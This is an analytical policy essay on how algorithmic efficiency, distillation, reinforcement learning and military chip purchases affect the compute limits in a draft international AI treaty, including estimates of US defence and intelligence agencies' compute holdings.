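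Distillation transfers ability from a strong model to a weaker one by training the weaker model to reproduce the strong one's answers and written reasoning. This requires only the strong model's output, so a ministry could try it without access to that model's weights. A company that watches its own servers may notice, as Anthropic says it did when MiniMax collected millions of Claude's answers. But Anthropic also says it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models.

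Distillation can take very little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, from 27% to 50%. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

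DeepSeek has published the best data. It built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, and in a 2025 paper in Nature it put the whole job at 147,000 hours on H800 chips. Training V3 itself had taken 2.8 million hours, so the additional training took about 5% as much chip-time. Spread over 100 days, 147,000 hours is the work of 61 chips. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each roughly equal to an H100 for this purpose, and could do it in two and a half days. (DeepSeek's figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.)

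Frontier developers have since moved far beyond that proportion. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. In March 2026 Lee Robinson of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, said that about a quarter of the compute behind its Composer 2 model went into the open Chinese model it started from, and the rest into Cursor's own training. For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders don't know the total compute or how it was split between pre-training and later training.

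Suppose a ministry holds a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as Grok 4 did, and gives it additional reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's proportion of 5%, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the base case's 40% utilisation, that takes about 7,200 H100e for 100 days, compared with 145,000 to train the same model from scratch. DeepSeek's 5% is a share of chip-time, so it already allows for chips sitting idle during reinforcement learning. If the right measure were 5% of the FLOP, and utilisation fell to 10%, the ministry would need 29,000 H100e.

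The table puts that example beside smaller and larger amounts of further training.

| Further training of an existing model | Amount | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| The MIRI draft's limit on post-training | 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| What DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 61 |
| 5% of Grok 4's total | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,200 |
| As much reinforcement learning as Grok 4 had | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 72,000 |
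| Enough to triple Grok 4's reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 |

The last row matters most for a state that wants to get ahead of the companies. Tripling post-training compute was an efficient way to improve a model when developers did little post-training, but that is mostly no longer true for a model like Grok 4. Its developer has already done so much reinforcement learning that tripling it would take as much compute as the original training run. So the head start is largest for a state that has a strong model with little post-training, and smallest for one that has the latest commercial release and wants something clearly better.

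### Narrow gains or a new level of ability

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each many attempts at the same problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but given enough attempts, the base models solved as many problems or more. On this evidence, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

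DeepSeek's own scores show how uneven the gains can be. R1 scored 80% on AIME, compared with 39% for V3, but on a test of short factual questions it scored 30%, compared with 25%. Practising mathematics doesn't teach a model facts that its pre-training data left out. Distillation is limited in a different way, because a student model mostly catches up with its teacher. DeepSeek trained one smaller model by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached 47% on AIME. The same model reached 73% when trained on R1's answers instead, still short of R1. A ministry could use distillation to copy a dangerous ability with little compute, but would struggle to get a new one that way.

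There is also substantial evidence on the other side. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and their model began to solve puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Their model was tiny by frontier standards, and Yue and colleagues also used fairly small ones, so neither result settles what happens at the scale of Grok 4. GPT-5 is better evidence for large models, because heavy post-training made it better than the larger GPT-4.5 at many kinds of useful work.

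Even a narrow improvement could breach a treaty. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check success, such as writing software, running machine-learning experiments and breaking into computers. These are among the abilities a negotiator would most want to control. A model that became much better only at cyberattack would breach a treaty written to prevent that skill. If the commercial model already had the skill and merely refused to use it, removing the refusals would take almost no compute.

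The doubts about post-training are stronger for superintelligence. No published result shows a few thousand chips turning a 2025 model into one that outperforms humans across the board, and each further gain takes more compute than the last, which suggests that they could not. That inference is based on public methods and models about a year old, so it is weaker for whatever the military may hold now.

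### Why one limit on training runs is not enough

Suppose a treaty had only the 10^24 FLOP ban on training runs. If the ban covered only models trained from scratch, a ministry with Grok 4's weights could do as much reinforcement learning as it liked. If it covered each later round of training separately, the ministry could still do ten to forty times as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1, and then start another round. If it counted all the compute in a model's history, the ministry would break the treaty by giving any recent frontier model even a little more training.

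A separate limit on further training avoids this, and the MIRI draft sets one at 10^23 FLOP. How much the limit would prevent depends on how the FLOP are counted. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1 come to between 3 × 10^22 and 11 × 10^22 FLOP, so R1 might have used less than a third of the limit or slightly exceeded it. Distillation on the scale of *s1* uses thousands of times less compute than the limit allows. The limit would stop a company or ministry from repeating what xAI did with Grok 4, but not from making the improvements that need the least compute.

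A limit on further training would also need some rules that a limit on pre-training doesn't need. It would have to add up the compute from successive rounds on the same model, or a party could split one large job into many small ones. It would also have to count the compute the model uses to generate its practice attempts, or the owner could report only the compute used to adjust the weights and leave out much of the total.

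Such a limit would be very hard to check inside an excluded site. In the base case, 29 H100e can perform 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, and 116 are enough at 10% utilisation. The classified training centre the Pentagon has discussed would almost certainly have more chips than that, perhaps for entirely innocent reasons. Nobody outside could tell whether a model was being trained to read satellite images or to break into a power grid.

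## How better algorithms shrink the requirement

Training a model of Grok 4's size in 100 days takes 145,000 H100e with 2025 methods. As methods improve, developers can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines greater efficiency. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, though it includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

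Better algorithms lower the number of chips needed for a capability breach, since the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. They don't change the number needed for a threshold breach, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 H100e for 100 days whatever the year.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure how fast efficiency improves is to pick a test score, find the model that has reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. If a score took 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^24 the next, efficiency improved tenfold. In practice, companies often keep their training compute secret, and the best models all score close to full marks on a test within a year or two, so few tests cover a long period.

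Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two old tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor between about 5 and 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training and predates reasoning models.

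The average halving time for image recognition is similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 9 months for one standard image test. But such figures depend heavily on the score chosen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the halving time was 7.7 months for models that labelled 60% of images correctly and 0.67 months for those that labelled 88% correctly.

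Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the short life of tests by combining 38 of them. From 1,324 scores by 179 models, they built a single scale on which GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences within a family come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of such progress, a developer can reach the same C with FLOP reduced by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

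That result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models in three families. The first two families give yearly factors of 5 and 4, and the third gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50 a year. When they looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

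The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty. He applied the simple method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten tests. For each of a dozen score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for compute. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, while an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted showed it falling almost 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

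As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. It also wrote much longer answers, so it took more compute to run.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments on the full post that the results for different score levels varied too widely to be reliable. One level implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Shah also thought that newer models look more efficient than they are, because developers train them to do well on the tests and because reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. He blamed two unusually inefficient models for the high rates, but withdrew that point when Scher excluded both and still got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold.

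DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost four times the draft treaty's limit. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah ended up fairly close, at about 3 × 10^23. Either figure is well below the limit.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, reviews these figures. Its best guess is that better algorithms, including post-training, cut the computing needed by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given date. If that was wrong, the true rate could have been as much as nine times slower. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see data that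 outsiders can't, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### Catching up is cheaper than leading

The figures of 6 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. Scher asked how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has demonstrated it. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate how much improved methods help at the frontier, so they left out models known to have learned from the output of larger ones.

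Distillation is a large part of why followers need less compute. An early example in Epoch AI's essay is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability and used 3% of the compute. Whoever trains the student saves compute only because someone else has already trained the teacher. A treaty that left existing models in use would leave those teachers available.

Distillation and other people's recipes are of little use for building something new. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while the methods developers share became only 7.5 times more efficient. Better methods helped most below the frontier.

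The same paper finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability, and that some efficiency improvements stay inside the company that made them. A ministry with mediocre methods might therefore need dozens of times as many chips as one with access to a leading company's engineers.

So the falling requirement applies most clearly to a state that wants an ability some company has already demonstrated. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, so there is no starting figure from which to calculate a reduced requirement.

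### The requirement after three years

The table divides the base case of 145,000 H100e by each estimated rate. The last column gives the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, would match a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025.

| Reduction per year | Source of the rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
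| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 5,400 | 5.7 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 670 | 3.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 14,500 | 1,450 | 145 | 2.7 |
| 20× | MIRI, overall guess | 7,300 | 360 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 60× | MIRI, highest estimate | 2,400 | 40 | Less than 1 | 1.5 |

I would not put much weight on the bottom rows, and neither would most people who have studied the subject. Scher's data cover two and a half years, and such a fast fall may not continue for another three. Even so, 3 and 6 times a year are both respectable estimates, and the choice between them changes the requirement after three years by a factor of eight.

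Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so by November 2026 the requirement would already have fallen to about 34,000 H100e if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, or 13,000 if they become 6 times as efficient.

Grok 4 may also be the wrong starting point. GPT-5 came out a month later, scored slightly higher on the *Rosetta Stone* scale and used about an eighth of the compute, or 18,000 H100e in the base case. Starting from GPT-5, the requirement after three years is about 670 H100e if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and about 80 if they become 6 times as efficient. These figures may be too low if OpenAI relied on larger models to prepare GPT-5's training data, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

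*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government would have to keep lowering the training threshold as algorithms improve, and that eventually a small unmonitored cluster would be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether. If the Grok 4 requirement shrank 6-fold each year, it would fall in about five years to 16 H100e, the most that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared.

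### Would progress continue under a treaty?

These rates come from years when the industry was growing fast. The number of staff at AI laboratories has risen by about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A treaty would cut off much of that growth, so there are reasons to think efficiency gains would slow.

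*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a slowdown. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small language models with and without the decade's main innovations, and found that those they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that scale. They argue that most of the difference arises because some innovations produce larger gains when developers use more compute.

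Their main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. They found the transformer about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher level, and they extrapolate to about 350 times at the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The other large gain came mostly from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

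On this account, some of what looks like steady invention was developers getting more out of a few old ideas as their budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a rate of 2.1 times a year, which would leave the base case at about 16,000 H100e after three years. They also warn that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress. But their experiments were tiny, so they had to extrapolate across four or five powers of ten to reach 2023 scale. They didn't test reinforcement learning or run their own experiments on data.

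In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, another co-author of the draft treaty, lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors needed. Developers could have produced half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

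However, counting innovations doesn't measure their combined value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests in which three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain on a small model. Improvements that need scale, chiefly the transformer, gave 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Some improvements that need scale are hard to spot early. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed to offer little on small models in 2019 but became important once models were large.

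Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it. He notes that a small experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to find many of the improvements that depend on scale. A defense ministry with 500 uninspected H100e could therefore run experiments of that size all year, even though it couldn't train a model like Grok 4.

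Better training data may also reduce the computing a ministry needs. In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) compared the model designs and training text of 2019 with those of recent years, and found that better text explained most of the improvement. They call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. But if their finding is even partly right, a ministry could gain a lot by filtering text more carefully, and it can already download some of the best filtered collections.

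### Banning the research as well

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, because limiting only compute would let capability keep growing through better methods. They use a rate of threefold improvement in algorithms each year and point out that the size at which inspectors must watch a cluster would shrink just as fast. They worry more about sudden jumps. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress, and there might be little warning of the next such discovery.

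They think the ban could be verified because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Most of these checks would fail inside an excluded site. Inspectors would not see the training runs, and staff with security clearances could go to prison for whistleblowing or for describing their work to a foreign interviewer. The ban would restrict universities and companies much more than the people working on military computers.

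Published methods would also stay available under a ban, and a government could hire engineers who know its companies' unpublished ones. So a ministry's requirement might fall quickly in the first year or two, as it adopted the best existing methods, and more slowly after that. I'd guess that a secret programme would improve its pre-training by less than 3 times a year, because it would have no open research to draw on and far fewer people and chips than the industry has now. That guess would be wrong if the programme could use AI systems in place of researchers. Epoch AI's essay suggests that a shortage of compute would probably still hold such a programme back, but leaves the question open.

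Without a research ban, there is much less reason to expect a slowdown. Companies could keep improving their methods on small runs, and the ministry could use whatever they published. An analyst might reasonably assume that algorithms improve 3-fold a year if a ban seemed to be working and 6- to 10-fold if there were none, though one discovery could bring several years of that progress at once.

### Faster chips

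Chips also improve, and a treaty has to account for that separately from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that "effective compute" grows about 10 times a year, a rate it gets by multiplying the gains from better hardware, more hardware and better algorithms. A cap stops growth in the amount of hardware, but whether it also stops the gains from better hardware depends on what it counts.

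A cap measured in H100e accounts for faster chips, since a chip that is twice as fast counts twice, but a cap on the number of chips doesn't. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, to mean a 32-fold gain over ten years, which is about 41% a year or 2.8-fold over three years. At that pace, a ministry allowed 1,000 chips could replace its H100s with newer models and have about 2,800 H100e after three years while staying within its quota. If its methods also improved by 3 times a year, it would need about 1,900 of the new chips to match Grok 4, compared with 5,400 H100s if only its methods improved. Under a cap of 1,000 H100e, it could keep only about 350 of the new chips.

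Counting in H100e still leaves a smaller gap because the unit ignores memory speed. A ministry could get more training out of the same number of H100e by upgrading to newer chips with faster memory, which would reach higher utilisation.

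## How much compute defence and intelligence agencies hold

No government publishes a count of the AI chips that its armed forces and spy agencies own or rent. Outsiders have to estimate it from the machines that agencies announce, the money they request, and the capacity that cloud companies run for them on classified networks. For the United States, the announced machines come to roughly 47,000 H100e, nearly all of it in one supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The purchases that American agencies requested in 2026 would add between 180,000 and more than a million. In the base case, a training run of Grok 4's size takes 145,000 H100e for 100 days, which is more than the announced machines provide but less than the requested purchases would add. Whether American agencies will have enough for such a run therefore depends largely on what Congress funds and when the chips start running.

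### Machines the agencies have announced

The largest known military supercomputer is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, and the laboratory uses it for classified simulations of nuclear warheads. It has about 44,000 AMD MI300A chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses. El Capitan belongs to the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, but any exclusion for military computing would very probably cover it.

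Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs OpenAI's o3, has 2,560 chips. A much smaller system began operating in July 2026 at the Naval Postgraduate School, which trains officers. It has 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips for research on weather, cybersecurity and disaster response (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so the system counts as about 180 H100e.

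The table shows how long each machine would need at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else.

| Machine | H100e | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School | 180 | 160 days | 220 years |
| Venado | 2,560 | 11 days | 16 years |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 16 hours | 11 months |

A computer used for teaching at a naval school could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about five months, and El Capitan could do so in less than a day. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take El Capitan most of a year, during which the laboratory could not use it to simulate warheads. The run might take longer because El Capitan uses AMD chips, and engineers have less practice with these than with the Nvidia chips used for most large training runs.

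These three machines are a minimum estimate of what the agencies hold. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips to test models before it uses them, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*, but the cluster's size is unclear. The estimate also leaves out any machines that agencies never mention.

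Governments used to own the most powerful computers. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which was more than fifty times as fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which covers about 500 systems, found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public systems 1.9-fold, so the gap has probably widened since.

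That share can't be reliably converted into a number of chips. Epoch AI puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100e, and a fifth of that would be 4 million, far more than announced machines or budgets can explain. Pilz and colleagues think their sample is broadly representative, but it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and draws heavily on public rankings and announcements, where government laboratories probably appear more often than companies do. They also count universities and civilian science in every country as part of the public sector.

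The data also leave out systems with less than 1% of the leading system's performance, a threshold of about 2,000 H100e in March 2025. A cluster of 500 H100e would therefore be missing, even though it is large enough to break the draft treaty's limit.

### The shortage on classified networks

Agencies also rent computing power, running their classified models mainly on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in data centres physically separate from those that serve the public. Outsiders don't know how many chips those data centres contain, but in May 2026 current and former officials told the New York Times that the agencies had too few of the newest ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the report, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

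According to those officials, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions require Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling, and the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house it. Anthropic's Mythos also runs best on the new chips but can use the previous generation. Partly for that reason, the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat.

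The report is good evidence about Grace Blackwell chips but weak evidence about the agencies' total compute. One rack of 72 can probably run a copy of a very large model, so agencies that could not test the newest ChatGPT must have had few such racks on their classified networks, or none. They could still have had tens of thousands of older chips, which can train a model even if they can't run OpenAI's latest. Officials also had a reason to stress the shortage, because the White House was seeking money to end it. A White House spokesman dismissed the account as "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

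In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly called compute "a bottleneck" and said his only sleepless nights came from the fear of running out of it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

Defence and intelligence agencies are limited partly by where they can put chips, because classified hardware has to sit in an accredited facility with security-cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. A company with plenty of chips therefore cannot simply assign some to a spy agency. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the leading laboratories, announced that it would work with Leidos, a large defence contractor, to offer its cloud inside such facilities. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) attributes the constraint to clearance rather than chips.

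CoreWeave's electricity figures give a rough estimate of its computing capacity. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, the one gigawatt that CoreWeave had running in early 2026 would power about 670,000 H100s. The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny by comparison. If it were 1% of the total, it would equal about 6,700 H100s. The planned service covers both training and running models, but the two companies had not signed definitive agreements, and CoreWeave has said that deployment will depend partly on congressional funding.

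Amazon announced a much larger plan in 2025, a $50 billion upgrade to its government cloud. If all of that money went to AI hardware at $50,000 per H100e, it would buy a million H100e. That figure is only an upper bound, because the upgrade covers government cloud services in general and it is unclear how much of it will be on classified networks.

*The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas and is moving ahead with data centres, among other projects. The number of chips these plans would involve can't be estimated yet. If companies ended up owning data centres on Army land, negotiators would have to decide whether the chips in them were military.

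### What the agencies have asked for

In May, the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for the spy agencies, and the administration began shifting another $800 million to buy capacity sooner. The Pentagon requested a much larger sum, $29.5 billion, in its budget for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The money would go towards an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres, supercomputers and AI chips that the government would own (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*).

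The budget also contains a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which may or may not be part of the AI Arsenal. The line had no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

Converting these sums into chips requires a price per H100e that includes the servers, the network and preferably the building. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. The draft treaty's price for sixteen H100s works out to about $31,000 per chip. A secure data centre would add to either figure.

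Newer chips cost less per H100e, because one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. A Blackwell chip, including its share of the servers and network, would have to cost $87,500 to be as expensive per H100e as the hardware in Colossus. A reasonable illustrative range is $25,000 to $50,000 per H100e, including buildings.

| Money | Status in November 2026 | Sum | H100e at $50,000 to $25,000 each |
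|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted from other programmes for intelligence computing | Available | $0.8 billion | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Requested | $4.2 billion | 84,000 to 168,000 |
| Spy agencies' chips | Requested | $9 billion | 180,000 to 360,000 |
| AI Arsenal | Requested | $29.5 billion | 590,000 to 1.2 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips twice. The NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office are both part of the Defense Department, so its budget may cover some of the spy agencies' chips.

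Some of the money would not buy computing hardware. The $9 billion is partly for buildings that can power and cool Grace Blackwell chips. The AI Arsenal includes an investment fund for energy systems, manufacturing, communications networks and logistics, which might add no computing. If only half of each sum bought hardware, at $35,000 per H100e, the $9 billion would yield about 129,000 H100e and the AI Arsenal about 421,000. The spy agencies' request would then fall slightly short of the base case, while the AI Arsenal would still yield almost three times that level.

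### What Congress has paid for

Before a budget request produces a working computer, Congress must appropriate the money, an agency must sign contracts that commit it (officials call this obligating), suppliers must deliver the hardware, and security officials must accredit the site. Of the sums in the table, only the $800 million was clearly available by November 2026, because the administration was taking it from money that Congress had already provided. There is no public figure for how much of it has gone into installed chips.

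The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, with $1.15 trillion to come through the normal yearly process and $350 billion through reconciliation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. All of the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure depends on reconciliation, but it is less clear how the rest of the AI Arsenal is divided between the two processes.

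Reconciliation faced resistance in Congress by the summer. MeriTalk reported in June that one congressional committee had called it "risky and uncoordinated" as a way to pay for major defence purchases. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that leading Republicans on the spending committees were unenthusiastic about it, and that a separate $87.6 billion emergency request contained no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey's firm has a commercial interest in that money.

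Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the extra $350 billion "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he will keep pushing for the money regardless of the midterm election results.

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee prepared its own bill, which moved part of the $350 billion into the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republican majority, puts the amount moved at nearly $69 billion. That includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, which leaves about $13 billion for everything else, including drones. If the AI Arsenal was mostly in the reconciliation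 request, the committee cannot have moved even half of it into the regular budget. This calculation doesn't apply if much of the AI Arsenal was in the regular request.

The bill was also far from becoming law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was a draft for committee use, dated 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress has not passed a spending bill by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes stopgap laws that continue the previous year's spending, which for Sovereign AI Infrastructure was zero.

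Spending on spy agencies is harder to track because their detailed budgets are secret. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill in July that gives priority to AI. Such a bill authorises programmes, but a separate spending bill has to fund them. No public document shows that Congress has approved the $9 billion, and any document that did might stay secret.

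Agencies can also take a long time to turn appropriated money into chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having obligated only half of the last reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. If Congress funded the whole AI Arsenal in late 2026 and the Pentagon moved at the same pace, it would have contracts for about $15 billion by late 2027. Accreditation would add to the delay. The officials who described the shortage in May expected a significant wait before AWS could install Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks, even if Congress approved the money at once.

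### Comparing American holdings with the base case

Current American holdings probably fall short of 145,000 H100e. Announced machines provide about a third of that amount. Making up the difference would take a hidden stock of about 98,000 H100e, which would cost $3.4 billion at $35,000 each. Such a stock seems unlikely because the agencies were running short of chips and had not budgeted for modern data centres. This evidence is indirect, though, and it is stronger for the spy agencies than for any weapons programme that has not disclosed its computers.

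The shortfall also depends on assumptions that a determined government could get around. El Capitan alone could finish a run of Grok 4's size in eleven months. The base case also assumes 2025 training methods. If training efficiency triples each year, the requirement has already fallen to about 34,000 H100e. El Capitan has more than that, though the laboratory would need methods as good as a leading company's.

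The requested purchases would exceed the base case of 145,000 H100e at almost any plausible price. The $9 billion would buy at least that many at any price up to about $62,000 each. At $35,000 per H100e, the AI Arsenal would pass 145,000 if a little over a sixth of its money went on hardware. It is uncertain whether Congress will fund the requests, and even a fully funded AI Arsenal probably wouldn't be running in full before 2028.

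An agency also has to connect its chips before it can use them all for one training run. Classified capacity is split among agencies and levels of secrecy, on networks designed to stay isolated. A hundred thousand chips in ten unconnected data centres could train ten medium-sized models, but would be hard to use for one large one. The Pentagon wants the AI Arsenal to centralise its supercomputers across the armed forces, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*. That would let the military do larger training runs even if the budget bought few new chips.

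### What the chips are for

The public evidence suggests that agencies want these chips mainly to run models. The officials complained in May that analysts could not use the latest ChatGPT. Stanley worried that soldiers were using AI faster than the Pentagon could supply the computing.

The way agencies handle secrets also favours running models over training them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which secret documents stay in a separate library, software looks up the ones relevant to a question, and a commercial model reads them and writes an answer. The system can then delete the exchange, so the model retains nothing. If an agency trained a model on all its secrets, an Iraq analyst might be able to get the names of informants in China from it. That risk gives agencies a strong reason to limit training on secret material, though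 the Pentagon plans to do some.

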